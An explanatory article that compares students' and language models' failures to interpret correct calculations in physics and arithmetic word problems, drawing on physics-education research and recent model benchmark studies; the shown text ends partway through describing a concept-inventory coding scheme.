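# When a language model calculates correctly but misses what the result means

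## What lies between a correct number and its physical meaning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. Researchers often test them on physics problems, because such a problem usually ends in a number or a formula that a grader can mark right or wrong. The marks have become very high. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, built a program around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and ran it five times on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. It got full marks every time. (Google released the model after the competition, so its training data may have included the problems.)

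In physics, people usually calculate a number to learn something about a situation. An astronomer divides one wavelength by another to find out whether a galaxy is moving away, and an engineer computes a stress to find out whether a beam will hold. A number's conceptual conclusion is what it implies about the situation, such as "the source is moving away" or "this beam would collapse". Sometimes a model shows a calculation-concept gap, meaning that it gets the number right but misses the conceptual conclusion, gets it wrong or fails to act on it.

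### Where the gap falls in a solution

Physics teachers saw this failure in students long before language models existed. Redish (2005), in *Problem Solving and the Use of Math in Physics Courses*, divided the use of mathematics in physics into four steps. A physicist first maps a physical system onto mathematics, choosing which features to keep and which equations relate them. The physicist then processes the mathematics by rearranging, solving and putting in numbers. The result is still only mathematics, so the third step is to interpret it by working out what it implies about the system. Finally, the physicist evaluates whether the result describes the system well enough or the model needs changing. Redish and Kuo (2014), in *Language of physics, language of math*, kept these steps but renamed the first "modeling".

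The calculation-concept gap occurs in the interpreting and evaluating steps, since a correct number means that, barring luck, modelling and processing went well. Teaching tends to skip the same two steps. Redish complained that instructors give students a ready-made model, let them do the manipulation, rarely ask them to interpret the result, and even less often ask whether the model was adequate.

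A question that Redish set an engineering class shows how the skipped steps matter. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, provided each photon brings enough energy. Einstein's equation for it is

$$eV_0 = hf - \Phi$$

where $hf$ is the energy of a photon of frequency $f$, $\Phi$ is the energy needed to free an electron, and $eV_0$ is the kinetic energy the fastest electrons have left over. The students had to suppose that light of a certain wavelength frees no electrons, and say what happens at a longer wavelength. A longer wavelength means a lower frequency and less energy per photon, so still nothing comes out. Nearly a quarter of the class answered that electrons would appear. The right-hand side was zero before, they reasoned, so after a change in $f$ it will not be zero, so there will be electrons. Their algebra is fine as far as it goes. The right-hand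 side does stop being zero; it goes negative, and no electron has negative kinetic energy. Physicists apply that condition without writing it down.

Redish and Kuo acknowledge that real work is messier than a four-step diagram. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) review harsher criticism, that step-by-step schemes separate physical from mathematical reasoning and run in only one direction. They start instead from what people use an equation for, and list six uses: calculating, describing, explaining, predicting, evaluating and exploring. They also adopt a point from research on mathematics teaching, that someone can be competent at manipulating symbols without being able to read them. The four steps still work well enough for finding where a solution fails, even if the reasoning didn't follow that order.

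Calculation can also lead to understanding, which is close to the opposite of calculating correctly but missing what the result means. *Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (Kuo, Hull and colleagues, 2019) describes two undergraduates who wondered whether a heavier block, starting at the same speed, slides farther across a rough surface. More mass means more friction but also more inertia. The students calculated the acceleration as $a = \mu g$ (the friction coefficient times the strength of gravity), saw that the mass had dropped out, and concluded that the two effects cancel. Kuo and colleagues call it "calculation-concept crossover" when someone uses a calculation to answer a question that doesn't ask for a number, or a conceptual argument to answer one that does.

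### A stretched hydrogen line

Here is a constructed example, with no test or model behind it. Hydrogen emits red light at a wavelength of 656.3 nanometres (billionths of a metre). An astronomer finds the same line in the light of a distant source at 721.9 nanometres. The ratio is 721.9/656.3 = 1.10. The relativistic Doppler formula turns that into a speed. In MSU Libraries' *Relativistic Addition of Velocities* it reads

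$$\lambda_{\text{obs}} = \lambda_s \sqrt{\frac{1+u/c}{1-u/c}}$$

where $\lambda_s$ is the wavelength at the source, $\lambda_{\text{obs}}$ the wavelength at the observer, $c$ the speed of light and $u$ the relative velocity, positive when the source moves away. Squaring the ratio and solving for $u$ gives

$$\frac{u}{c} = \frac{1.10^2 - 1}{1.10^2 + 1} = \frac{0.21}{2.21} \approx 0.095$$

or about 28,500 kilometres per second.

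If motion caused the shift, the source is receding. Working this out doesn't require the formula, because a receding source lengthens the observed wavelength (a redshift) and an approaching source shortens it (a blueshift).

If the expansion of the universe caused the shift, the received wavelength divided by the emitted one equals the factor by which the universe has expanded since the light set off, as *Why CMB physics?* explains. In that case, distances have grown by a tenth, and 0.095c is only the speed that a source would need in a non-expanding space to produce the same shift. Redshift is fundamentally a time-dilation effect, according to *Cosmological models (Cargèse lectures 1998)* (1998), so a flare that lasts ten days at the source lasts eleven as seen from here. According to the same lectures, a measured redshift cannot by itself show how much comes from expansion and how much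 from local motion of the source or the observer, so a careful answer states that it assumes expansion.

A model can arrive at 0.095c without writing the word "away". Its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, could be to divide, square, subtract one, add one, and divide again. A reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, might write more steps and check the division twice, and could still stop at 0.095c.

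The model could even reach the correct speed with the wavelength ratio inverted. Dividing 656.3 by 721.9 gives 0.909, and the same algebra then yields −0.095c, which means the source is approaching the observer. People usually drop the minus sign when a question asks for a speed, and the two answers are then identical. Final-answer scoring, which grades only the last number or expression and ignores how the solver reached or interpreted it, would give both full marks.

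The MSU Libraries text avoids this mistake in a worked example about a galaxy that recedes at 0.825c and emits radio waves 0.525 metres long. Before calculating anything, the solution notes that the observed wavelength should be longer. The calculation gives 1.70 metres, and the solution then compares the two wavelengths. That comparison takes a sentence or two and is all the interpretation and evaluation this problem requires.

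The documented failure closest to the hydrogen example involves redshift, the stretching of light's wavelength by cosmic expansion. *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on the 2022 to 2025 papers of the international olympiad in astronomy and astrophysics. One question asked at what wavelengths to look for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell that a civilisation builds around its star to capture the energy, in a distant galaxy. The sphere's temperature fixes the wavelength at which it glows most brightly, and redshift then lengthens that wavelength on the way here. GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 all left out the redshift; only Gemini 2.5 Pro included it. For a sphere at 300 kelvin and the ratio of 1.10 above, leaving it out gives 9.7 micrometres instead of 10.6.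 The final answers were wrong too, so this is not a clean case of a correct number with a missed meaning. But the mistake is related, because the models gave the wavelength of light leaving the sphere as the wavelength of light reaching a telescope.

Five months later Huang reported a model doing the reverse. Before running the physics olympiad problems, Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview review the exam paper itself. One problem concerned an emitter in the Milky Way, and the official solution correctly derived its velocity relative to the Sun along the line of sight:

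$$v = v_\odot \left(\frac{R_\odot}{R} - 1\right)\sin\ell$$

Here $v_\odot$ is the Sun's orbital speed, $R_\odot$ and $R$ are the distances of the Sun and the emitter from the galactic centre, and $\ell$ is an angle of 30 degrees. A figure in the problem put the emitter closer to the centre than the Sun. That makes the bracket positive, so the emitter is moving away and its frequency should drop. But another figure showed three peaks, all shifted to higher frequency. Gemini caught the contradiction, and Huang, who could find no earlier public mention of it, corrected the figure before testing. The exam setters had the right formula but overlooked what its sign meant. However, Huang had asked Gemini to review the paper, which is easier than noticing an inconsistency halfway through a calculation.

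### A wave at twice the speed of light

The hydrogen line leads to a perfectly possible result that somebody has to read. Other results should stop the reader cold. A problem in the OpenStax textbook *College Physics for AP Courses*, with a worked solution on the website College Physics Answers, has a researcher measure the wavelength of a 1.20-gigahertz electromagnetic wave as 0.500 metres. Speed is frequency times wavelength:

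$$1.20 \times 10^{9}\ \text{Hz} \times 0.500\ \text{m} = 6.00 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m/s}$$

The multiplication is correct, and the result is twice the speed of light. So the conceptual conclusion concerns the inputs: the wavelength is too long or the frequency is too high. In empty space a 1.20-gigahertz wave is 0.250 metres long, and a wave 0.500 metres long has a frequency of 0.600 gigahertz. The product alone cannot show which measurement went wrong. (Inside a metal waveguide the crests of a wave can move faster than light without carrying a signal that fast, so the textbook is assuming a wave in open space.)

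Anyone who reads part (b) of the problem, "What is unreasonable about this result?", knows that something is wrong with the speed calculated in part (a) and only has to find it. A solver given only part (a) has to notice this unprompted. The right response would be to reject the problem, or in engineering the design, as physically impossible instead of reporting a solution.

### Four forms of failure

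In the mildest form, a model reports 0.095c and draws no conclusion from it. That is enough if the user asked only for a speed, but it is a failure if the question or the next step needed the direction.

A model can also draw the wrong conclusion, for instance by computing 1.10 correctly and then describing the source as approaching. This error is easier to detect because it appears in the text.

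Models also sometimes accept an impossible result, such as 6.00 × 10⁸ metres per second for the speed of the wave. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) warned that, without guidance or checking, models may produce solutions that look mathematically plausible but violate physical principles. When an astronomy olympiad problem asked for an estimate of the Earth's temperature if a Dyson sphere blocked all incoming sunlight, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 assumed 0 kelvin, absolute zero. They overlooked that the sphere would absorb the sunlight, warm up and radiate heat of its own.

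Some models have also given false explanations for an impossible result. Aaronson and Davis (2023), in *“Motivated” Numerical Science Problems*, asked GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, how much time an airliner would save by flying from New York to Tel Aviv through a straight tunnel in the Earth. Using a tool for running code, the model calculated that the tunnel would be about 9,115 kilometres long and the ordinary flight about 9,100. It described this as surprising and attributed it to the Earth not being a perfect sphere. But a straight line is the shortest path between two points, so the tunnel can't be longer than the flight, whatever the Earth's shape. This is a mixed case, because the model miscalculated the tunnel's length and then failed to recognise the error.

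In the last form, the model states the correct conclusion but doesn't act on it. It might write that nothing travels faster than light, then use a speed of 6.00 × 10⁸ metres per second to calculate how long a signal takes to arrive. Or it might note that a beam would collapse and submit the design anyway. Because the correct conclusion appears in the text, a grader has to check what the model did next to detect this form.

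### Ordinary errors, and what graders count

An arithmetic error or a wrong formula can produce the reverse of this gap, a wrong number with a correct physical conclusion. If a model miscalculates the ratio of the hydrogen wavelengths as 1.01, the speed it calculates will be far too low, but it can still conclude correctly that the source is receding. If it calculates the ratio correctly but uses the low-speed approximation, which multiplies $c$ by the ratio minus one, it gets 0.10c, about 5% too high, and the direction is still right.

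Misreading a symbol can make the number itself wrong. Redish and Kuo describe a quiz in which a force $F$ acts on a small charge $q$, so the electric field is $E = F/q$, and students had to say what the field becomes when a charge of $-3q$ replaces $q$. The field stays the same because it does not depend on the test charge. More than half of nearly 200 students answered $-E/3$, treating $F$ as fixed although the force changes with the charge. They did understand too little of the physics, but they made their mistake in modelling, so their answer was already wrong before they could interpret it.

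Published tallies of model errors mostly describe these upstream faults, even when they use the word "conceptual". Pinheiro and colleagues found that every model lost more points in the theory papers to conceptual errors, meaning incorrect approaches, misapplied formulas and flawed reasoning, than to any other kind. The models lost very few points to calculation errors. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) counts answers that apply the wrong physics as conceptual errors, and finds that such errors dominate among weaker models but are uncommon among stronger ones. *PhysElite* (2026), a study of olympiad problems, sorts failures into six types, including misreading the set-up, picking the wrong physical law and making a numerical mistake, but has no type for getting the right number and missing its meaning.

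Final-answer scoring makes the gap even harder to see. Huang points out that several earlier evaluations on the 2025 physics olympiad gave each sub-problem the higher of two marks, one for the answer and one for the steps. A correct final answer therefore always earned full credit, which inflated scores when the reasoning was bad. Pinheiro and colleagues instead told the models to "think step by step" and warned them that a correct answer with flawed reasoning would earn nothing. Two former olympiad contestants marked every solution by hand.

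But hand marking helps only if the marking scheme requires the conclusion. *PRL-Bench* (2026), a test of research-level physics, has a grader go through each problem part by part and choose a single label: formulaic or conceptual error, derivation error, calculation error, incomplete, or correct. If a part requires the speed of the hydrogen source and the model answers 0.095c, the label is "correct", and the tally doesn't show whether the model could have given the direction. Testing that requires a second question about the same source.

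## Students, the bus problem and word problems given to models

In 1982, a national assessment in the United States asked 13-year-olds how many buses the army needs to take 1,128 soldiers to a training site if each bus holds 36. Division gives 31 with 12 left over. The 12 remaining soldiers also need a bus, so the answer is 32.

Carpenter and colleagues reported the results in 1983, and Schoenfeld's *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results* (1988) repeats them. Seventy percent of the pupils who worked the problem did the long division correctly, but only 23% gave the correct answer, 32. Another 29% wrote "31 remainder 12", and 18% wrote 31. These three groups make up the 70%, so about two-thirds of the pupils who divided correctly gave a wrong number of buses.

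The answer "31 remainder 12" is a very clear example of the gap between calculation and concept, because the pupil divides correctly but doesn't turn the result into a number of buses. The answer 31 is harder to interpret. Some of those pupils may have dropped the remainder out of habit, and others may have thought the 12 leftover soldiers could squeeze onto the 31 buses. The percentages don't distinguish between these two groups.

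American educators then argued about which pupils to worry about. Rothstein (2000), in *A Teacher in the Trenches of the Nation's Math Wars*, describes advocates of more drill, who in effect focused on the 30% who could not divide, and opponents, who worried more about the children who couldn't picture a last bus with 24 empty seats. Rothstein also visited a fourth-grade class that was working out how many cases of 24 juice cans it would take to give 250 children one can each. One group answered 11 cases, with 14 remaining. The teacher asked whether the remainder was kids or cans. Eleven cases hold 264 cans, so 14 cans are left over. Dividing 250 by 24 gives 10 with a remainder of 10, which means that ten cases would leave 10 children without a can. Both calculations are correct, but a pupil who can't tell which remainder is which doesn't know whether to order another case.

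### Why pupils stop at the number

Schoenfeld put much of the blame on teaching. Many American teachers taught a "key word" method for word problems. For example, a problem might ask, "If John has 8 apples and gives 5 to Mary, how many does he have left?" The word "left" signals subtraction, so the pupil takes the smaller number from the larger. Some pupils told interviewers that they circled the numbers and then read the problem backwards from the last word, because the key word usually comes near the end. Pupils can use this method to answer ordinary school problems correctly without picturing John or the apples, and it may teach them that they don't need to.

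Some students calculate even when a problem has no sensible answer. A French study from 1980 asked children the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. According to Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, 78% of first- and second-graders did a sum with the two numbers, such as 26 + 10 = 36. The children may have known that the animals have nothing to do with the captain's age. They may have calculated anyway because they believed that a school problem doesn't have to make sense and that the teacher expects a number.

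Older students also ignored conclusions they had reached themselves. Schoenfeld asked college students to prove a geometry result, then gave them a construction problem that the proof directly answered. Nearly a third began the construction with guesses that contradicted what they had just proved. They treated proving and constructing as separate activities.

### Two questions about the same physics

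The bus problem needs a calculation and an interpretation, but a pupil gives one answer for both. Physics teachers have tried testing the two separately. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave a conventionally taught class two circuit problems, each marked out of ten. The conventional problem took about a page of algebra. The conceptual problem showed three light bulbs, A, B and C, and a switch that connects a bare wire across bulb C. Students had to say what happens to the brightness of the bulbs, the current from the battery, the voltages and the total power when the switch is closed. C goes out because all the current bypasses it through the wire. The battery then drives more current because the circuit has one fewer bulb, so A and B get brighter.

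The class averaged 6.9 on the conventional problem and 4.9 on the conceptual one. About half the students (52%) had scores within three points of each other on the two problems, but 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual one. Over 40% believed that the battery's current stays the same and splits, part going through the wire and part through bulb C. This belief gives the right answer for C, which does get dimmer, but wrong answers to most of the other questions, so many students scored exactly 2.

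The two problems used different circuits, so the scores show that students can be good at circuit algebra and bad at predicting how circuits behave. They don't show that any student misread their own result.

Singh (2016), in *Coupling Conceptual and Quantitative Problems to Develop Expertise in Introductory Physics Students*, used more closely matched pairs of problems. In the quantitative problem of one pair, a tugboat tows a ship of mass $M$ from rest with constant force $F$ for a time $t$, and the student has to pick the formula for the ship's momentum. In the conceptual problem, two identical tugboats tow the massive Queen Mary and the much lighter Minnow for the same time, and the student has to say which ship ends up with more momentum. Both ships end up with the same momentum, because it equals $Ft$, which doesn't depend on mass.

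The participants were students in calculus-based college physics courses who had already covered the material. Some received both questions of a pair, always with the calculation first, and others received only one. Nobody told them the questions were paired. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

| Situation | Calculation alone | Calculation in a pair | Concept alone | Concept in a pair |
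|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed ships | 59 | 54 | 31 | 58 |
| Hoops rolling down a ramp | 34 | 38 | 23 | 30 |
| People on a slide | 81 | 76 | 55 | 80 |
| Projectiles | 52 | 56 | 44 | 51 |
| Something falling into a moving boat or cart | 49 | 49 | 53 | 71 |

Adding the calculation raised students' scores on the conceptual question by 18 to 27 points in three of the five pairs, and the smaller rises in the other two could be chance. Adding the conceptual question didn't improve scores on the calculation. In the slide pair, students first calculated the speed of one person at the bottom of a slide five metres high, then compared two people of different mass. The second question gave them a reason to interpret their algebra, and several correctly explained in discussions that the mass had cancelled in the calculation, so it couldn't matter in the comparison.

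The hoop problem is an exception because most of the students whose reasoning Singh could examine forgot that a rolling hoop has energy from rotation as well as forward motion, so they had no correct calculation to learn from.

The groups were large, with 289 students answering both questions and between 138 and 215 answering only one, but some of the gain could come from stronger classes getting both questions. Singh (2016), in *Assessing Student Expertise in Introductory Physics with Isomorphic Problems, Part II*, a longer paper on the same work, explains that the instructors of the nine courses decided which questions their classes got, and describes no random assignment. Students did about equally well on the calculation with and without the conceptual question, which is some reassurance. But that comparison doesn't cover the students who got only the conceptual question, and they might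 have been weaker.

Some students also reached the correct conceptual answer from a wrong calculation. They chose $Fd$, force times distance, as the ship's momentum. That formula doesn't contain the mass either, so they concluded that the ships had equal momentum, often assuming that both had travelled the same distance. In fact, the lighter ship goes farther in the same time. Anyone grading only the second question would credit these students with understanding they didn't have.

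Students who had only the conceptual question could have made up a calculation to help themselves. They could have picked a mass for each ship, calculated both momenta and compared them, but almost none did. In interviews, Singh encouraged students who were stuck to try this, and most were still reluctant and preferred to go with their gut feeling. The two undergraduates with the sliding blocks did what most of Singh's students avoided when they calculated an acceleration to settle an argument about mass.

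Singh suggests that the conversion may overload a beginner's mind. Students can also combine equations in any order and still reach the answer, while a verbal argument usually has to follow one order, and a single mistake spoils it. This difference could also explain why some students do better on page-long calculations than on questions that a physicist answers in half a minute.

Singh gave students two problems about a car at rest on a slope, held by a cable in one and by friction in the other. The other forces on the car are identical, so the cable and the friction must pull equally hard. Yet 72% of the students got the cable's force right, and only 28% got the friction right. Around 40% answered 11,700 newtons for the friction, multiplying the coefficient of friction by the force pressing the car against the slope. The multiplication is correct, but it gives the most that friction could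 supply before the car slips, not what it supplies here. In interviews, students explained that friction has a special formula and tension doesn't. The word "friction" prompted a calculation, roughly as "left" does in the problem about apples.

### What models do with school problems

Strohmaier and colleagues, who work in mathematics education, gave language models some of the field's old problems. They first reviewed 213 studies, published up to the end of 2024, that had tested models on word problems. Of these studies, 146 used GSM8K, a collection of school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Nearly all of GSM8K consists of what the field calls standard problems, which can be solved by a straightforward calculation with the given numbers, without considering the real situation as the bus problem requires.

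A program can score well on such collections by using shortcuts. The review cites a 2021 experiment on two older collections, in which researchers deleted the question from each problem and left only the story. Programs of the time still gave the original problem's correct answer in 60 to 80% of cases. School problems are so predictable that these programs, like the pupils who read backwards, could often get the answer without using the question.

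For their own test, Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, five times each. They read the answers instead of having a program check only the last number. On the standard problems the models scored between 86% and 100%, and the reasoning model o3 solved all 213 of them on every attempt. It also got a perfect score on 20 problems from PISA, the international school assessment. 15-year-olds had averaged 41% on those 20 problems.

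The models did less well on the classic trick problems from research on children. The share of acceptable answers was 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 57% for GPT-4o mini, 72% for GPT-4.1, 79.5% for o3 and 80% for GPT-5. Each model gave 195 answers to these 39 problems, so o3 and GPT-5 differ by only one answer.

In one of the two main forms of the trick, the problem depends on a fact about the world that the text leaves out. For example, if Steve buys four 2.5-metre planks and wants one-metre planks, he gets eight, not ten, because two half-metre offcuts don't make a one-metre plank. The models mostly handled these problems well. Across all the problems of this type, the share of answers that properly took the real world into account rose from 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 85% for o3. For a problem about estimating Christmas card sales after December, o3's answer was about zero, with the explanation that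 people stop buying the cards once Christmas is over.

Other problems have missing information or describe an impossible situation, so the solver should refuse or repair them. The models declined in about a third of cases, mostly when the question was plainly unrelated to the numbers, as with the captain's age. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo explained that the animals don't determine how old the captain is. The models often answered problems with subtler flaws, and o3 calculated an answer to 29% of the nonsensical problems without pointing out anything odd. In another answer, o3 multiplied weekly savings of $275 by a harvest season of 1,181 weeks and reported $324,775. The product is correct, but a harvest season can't last almost 23 years. GPT-4.1 called it unusual that Jill had ended up with −3 peaches, but continued the calculation.

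The set-up may have made the models look worse than they are. Each one was told "You're solving a mathematical word problem", which encourages a numerical answer, and Strohmaier and colleagues think that prompting for plausibility checks would very likely raise the scores. Some of the marking is also debatable. In one problem, a man wants to stretch a rope between poles 12 metres apart and has to tie together pieces of 1.5 metres. He needs more than the eight pieces that division gives, because knots use up rope. Of the five models' 25 attempts, only one, by GPT-5, was right. Plenty of adults would also answer eight, assuming the setter didn't care about knots.

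The review gives no separate score for a bus problem. Its evidence covers models up to August 2025, and all five are now more than a year old. The best of them failed one time in five on the set.

Strohmaier and colleagues explain the models' failures mainly by how the models work. A language model turns text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. On their account, the model translates a problem directly into a solution without building a picture of the situation, so it "doesn't make sense" of any word problem, including the ones it gets right.

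GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 both produce text token by token, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave acceptable answers to half the trick problems and GPT-5 to four-fifths, so token-by-token generation doesn't explain the difference between them. We also can't tell from a score whether a model that solves the plank problem correctly has represented the planks in some way or has picked up a pattern from similar problems.

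Their second explanation, which is more modest and easier to test, is that the usual collections contain mostly standard problems with a single numerical answer, and few that a model should question or refuse to answer. If developers train models towards standard problems, they reward the same habit that Schoenfeld saw in classrooms. More training on flawed problems should then reduce the failures.

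### One bus too many

A similar-looking mistake can have a different cause. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a problem about a school trip. The school has 67 classrooms with 66 students each, and a bus has 6 seats. The model correctly calculated 4,422 students and 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737. It then explained that there can't be a fraction of a bus, rounded up, and answered 738.

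The pupils in 1982 found a remainder but didn't consider what it meant for the number of buses. Claude did think about the buses, but it rounded up when there was no remainder. It wrote down the fact about buses that the pupils had failed to apply, so it's hard to blame the error on ignorance of how buses work. A grader who sees only "738" would not learn how the error happened.

Vendrow and colleagues then generated similar problems to see when the mistake occurred. It was more common when the correct answer had few divisors, as 737 (11 × 67) does, and when the answer was prime, the model wrongly rounded up 20% of the time. Whether the number of buses is prime makes no difference to a school trip. It is hard to think of a classroom habit or a belief about teachers that would produce this pattern in a child, and the experiment doesn't explain what produced it in Claude.

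The same study found another failure that involved no arithmetic and resembled that of Schoenfeld's geometry students. Given a passage of history and asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that a Russian blockade came before a treaty, then gave the blockade as its answer. The cause is hardly likely to be the same, though. The students ignored their own proof because they thought of proofs and constructions as separate subjects, which can hardly explain why a model gets "second" wrong one line after putting the events in order, especially as other models had no trouble with the same wording.

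The research on students is useful for finding test questions for models. It also gives good reason not to assume that a solver who calculates correctly can interpret the result. Singh's results suggest that a conceptual question may get a different answer when a calculation comes just before it. But mental overload and the belief that school problems needn't make sense are explanations for people's mistakes, and applying either to a model requires separate evidence.

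Researchers also need different methods to get that evidence from students and from models. Schoenfeld and Singh learned much of what they knew about causes by talking to students. Strohmaier and colleagues warn that asking a model how it solved a problem only makes it generate more text, which may not describe what it did. But researchers can give a model hundreds of versions of the same bus problem, which is how Vendrow and colleagues found the link to prime numbers.

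## Relative velocity: two approaching missiles and a test on moving observers

Relative velocity is how fast, and in which direction, one thing moves as seen from another. Two cars driving side by side on a motorway have zero velocity relative to each other, although both pass the trees at 110 kilometres per hour. Simple relative velocity problems need little more than an addition or a subtraction, so a model that gets one wrong probably hasn't made an arithmetic mistake.

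In August 1958 Martin Gardner, who wrote a column on mathematical games for Scientific American, set a puzzle about two missiles. They start 1,317 miles apart on a collision course. The slower missile flies at 9,000 miles per hour and the faster one at 21,000. Readers had to work out, without pencil and paper, how far apart the missiles are one minute before they collide.

The solution in Scientific American's *Math Puzzle* works backwards from the collision. In one minute the slower missile covers 9,000/60 = 150 miles and the faster one 21,000/60 = 350 miles, so they are 500 miles apart a minute before they meet. In February 2025, after many readers wrote in, the magazine added a simpler solution. Seen from one missile, the other approaches at 30,000 miles per hour, which is 500 miles per minute.

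Neither solution uses the 1,317 miles. The starting distance only determines when the missiles collide, 1,317/500 = 2.63 minutes after the start. If they had started 5,000 miles apart, they would still be 500 miles apart a minute before colliding.

### How ChatGPT got from 500 to 817

The journalist Meghan Bartels gave ChatGPT the puzzle for Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here’s Why*. ChatGPT calculated in two different ways that the missiles travel 500 miles in one minute. That was the correct answer to the puzzle, but ChatGPT then subtracted 500 from 1,317 and answered 817.

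The subtraction is also correct, and 817 miles is how far apart the missiles are one minute after the start. ChatGPT had calculated how much the gap shrinks in a minute, but it missed that the gap must be exactly that wide one minute before it closes.

Bartels told ChatGPT that it was wrong and suggested that it answer as a mathematics professor would, but neither helped. It found the right answer only when Bartels told it that the starting distance was irrelevant. That was a big hint, because most of the puzzle is working out which numbers matter. When Bartels then changed the missiles to boats and used different numbers, ChatGPT made the same mistake again.

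The article doesn't specify which version of ChatGPT Bartels used. It had appeared by 25 May 2023, the date of the University of Michigan School of Information's *UMSI researchers Merve Hickok and Kentaro Toyama talk AI with Scientific American* (2023). At the time, free users had GPT-3.5, and subscribers could choose GPT-4. The article also doesn't report how often ChatGPT would have failed if Bartels had repeated the test in many new chats.

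Nobody seems to have published a retest on newer models. A retest in Gardner's wording would show little, because a model could answer 500 from memory. Boing Boing's *How to get better at solving puzzles* (2019) reprinted the puzzle online from one of Gardner's books years before ChatGPT.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) avoided this problem by using edited versions of famous puzzles that models solve readily. People made a small change to each puzzle so that its solution became trivial. In one edited puzzle, a person walks past 100 closed lockers and opens every one, so all 100 end up open. The original requires working out how many times each door changes. The editors checked whether large models still gave the old solution, and tried another edit if they didn't. The edited puzzles therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. A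 similar edit to Gardner's puzzle could ask for the distance one minute after the start. The right answer would then be 817, and an answer of 500 would suggest that the model had memorised the original solution.

### Cyclists, cars and a brick

Other models have calculated a closing speed and then failed to use it. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) includes a problem about two cyclists, Alicia and Beth, who set off towards each other from cities 45 miles apart. Alicia rides at 18 miles per hour and Beth at 12, and the question is how far from Alicia's city they meet. Before the training the paper studies, a model correctly wrote that the distance shrinks at 30 miles per hour. In this problem the starting distance is essential, and the model only had to divide 45 by 30 to find that the cyclists meet after an hour and a half, when Alicia has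 ridden 27 miles. Instead it wrote that this method gave no simple equation, tried something else and ended with an illogical result.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, changed a key condition in simple puzzles. In one problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres per hour, so they meet after 300/130 ≈ 2.3 hours. In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The cars' relative speed is 130 kilometres per hour in both versions, and only the direction differs. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered as if the cars would still meet. The English translation says the cars travel in "opposite directions", which is slightly ambiguous because approaching cars do too, but o1 also failed on the original Chinese.

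The same model also failed a problem about a boat that does 15 kilometres per hour in still water. The boat drifts downstream for eight hours on a current of 3 kilometres per hour, and the question is how long the trip back takes. A drifting boat moves with the current, so it covers 24 kilometres, and the return at 15 − 3 = 12 kilometres per hour takes two hours. But o1 made a modelling error by adding the boat's own speed to the current, which gave a distance of 144 kilometres and a wrong answer of 12 hours.

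Across 158 pairs of text problems, o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the changed versions. When Yan and colleagues told it that the problems were correct and to take them literally, its score on the changed versions rose to 41%. Few of the problems are about motion, so these scores mostly measure whether a model notices a changed condition. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

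In GDELT Project's *ChatGPT's Puzzling Inability To Solve A Simple Physics Riddle*, an undated anecdote about an early ChatGPT, a car drives at 100 miles per hour while a person standing on its hood drops a brick from one inch up. The brick is already moving with the car, so it lands at only about 2.3 feet per second. In four of five attempts, ChatGPT predicted serious damage to the windshield, usually because it treated the brick as standing still while the car ran into it. The remaining attempt was the reverse of the calculation-concept gap, because ChatGPT correctly expected little damage but gave the wrong speed for the brick, 3.27 feet per second.

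### Twenty-one unpublished questions

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more systematically in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*. A concept inventory is a validated multiple-choice test of physical understanding that needs little or no calculation. They used the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which has 21 questions about how motion looks to different observers, such as someone on a boat or on an accelerating train. Three of the researchers had helped develop it at the University of Trento. Neither the questions nor the answers had appeared online, so the models couldn't have memorised them, although the physics is standard textbook material.

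In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave screenshots of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and to Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question 30 times, for a total of 1,890 responses. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%. A group of 267 first-year physics students averaged 62%.

GPT-5.2 was at a disadvantage because it ran with its reasoning mode off, while the Gemini models ran with theirs on. The researchers wanted to fix the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and OpenAI allowed that only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 85 to 86%.

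The comparison with students is also rough, because the students took the test on paper in Italian and answered each question once, while the models got an English translation. In one question, the translation used "comoving" for a frame of reference attached to a moving body. GPT-5.2 without reasoning answered this question correctly once in 30 attempts. It often took the word to mean a frame that matches the body's speed only for an instant, in which the body can still accelerate. When the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", its score on the question rose to 80%, and they used that result in the averages.

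### Three codes for each response

The prompt told each model to describe the picture, then reason through the physics, then choose an answer. The researchers coded every response, including the correct ones, on three yes-or-no points:

- The visual code records whether the model described the picture correctly.
- The physics code records whether it applied the right physics, even if it had misread the picture.
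- The coordination code records whether the chosen answer follows from what the model wrote, even if what it wrote was wrong.

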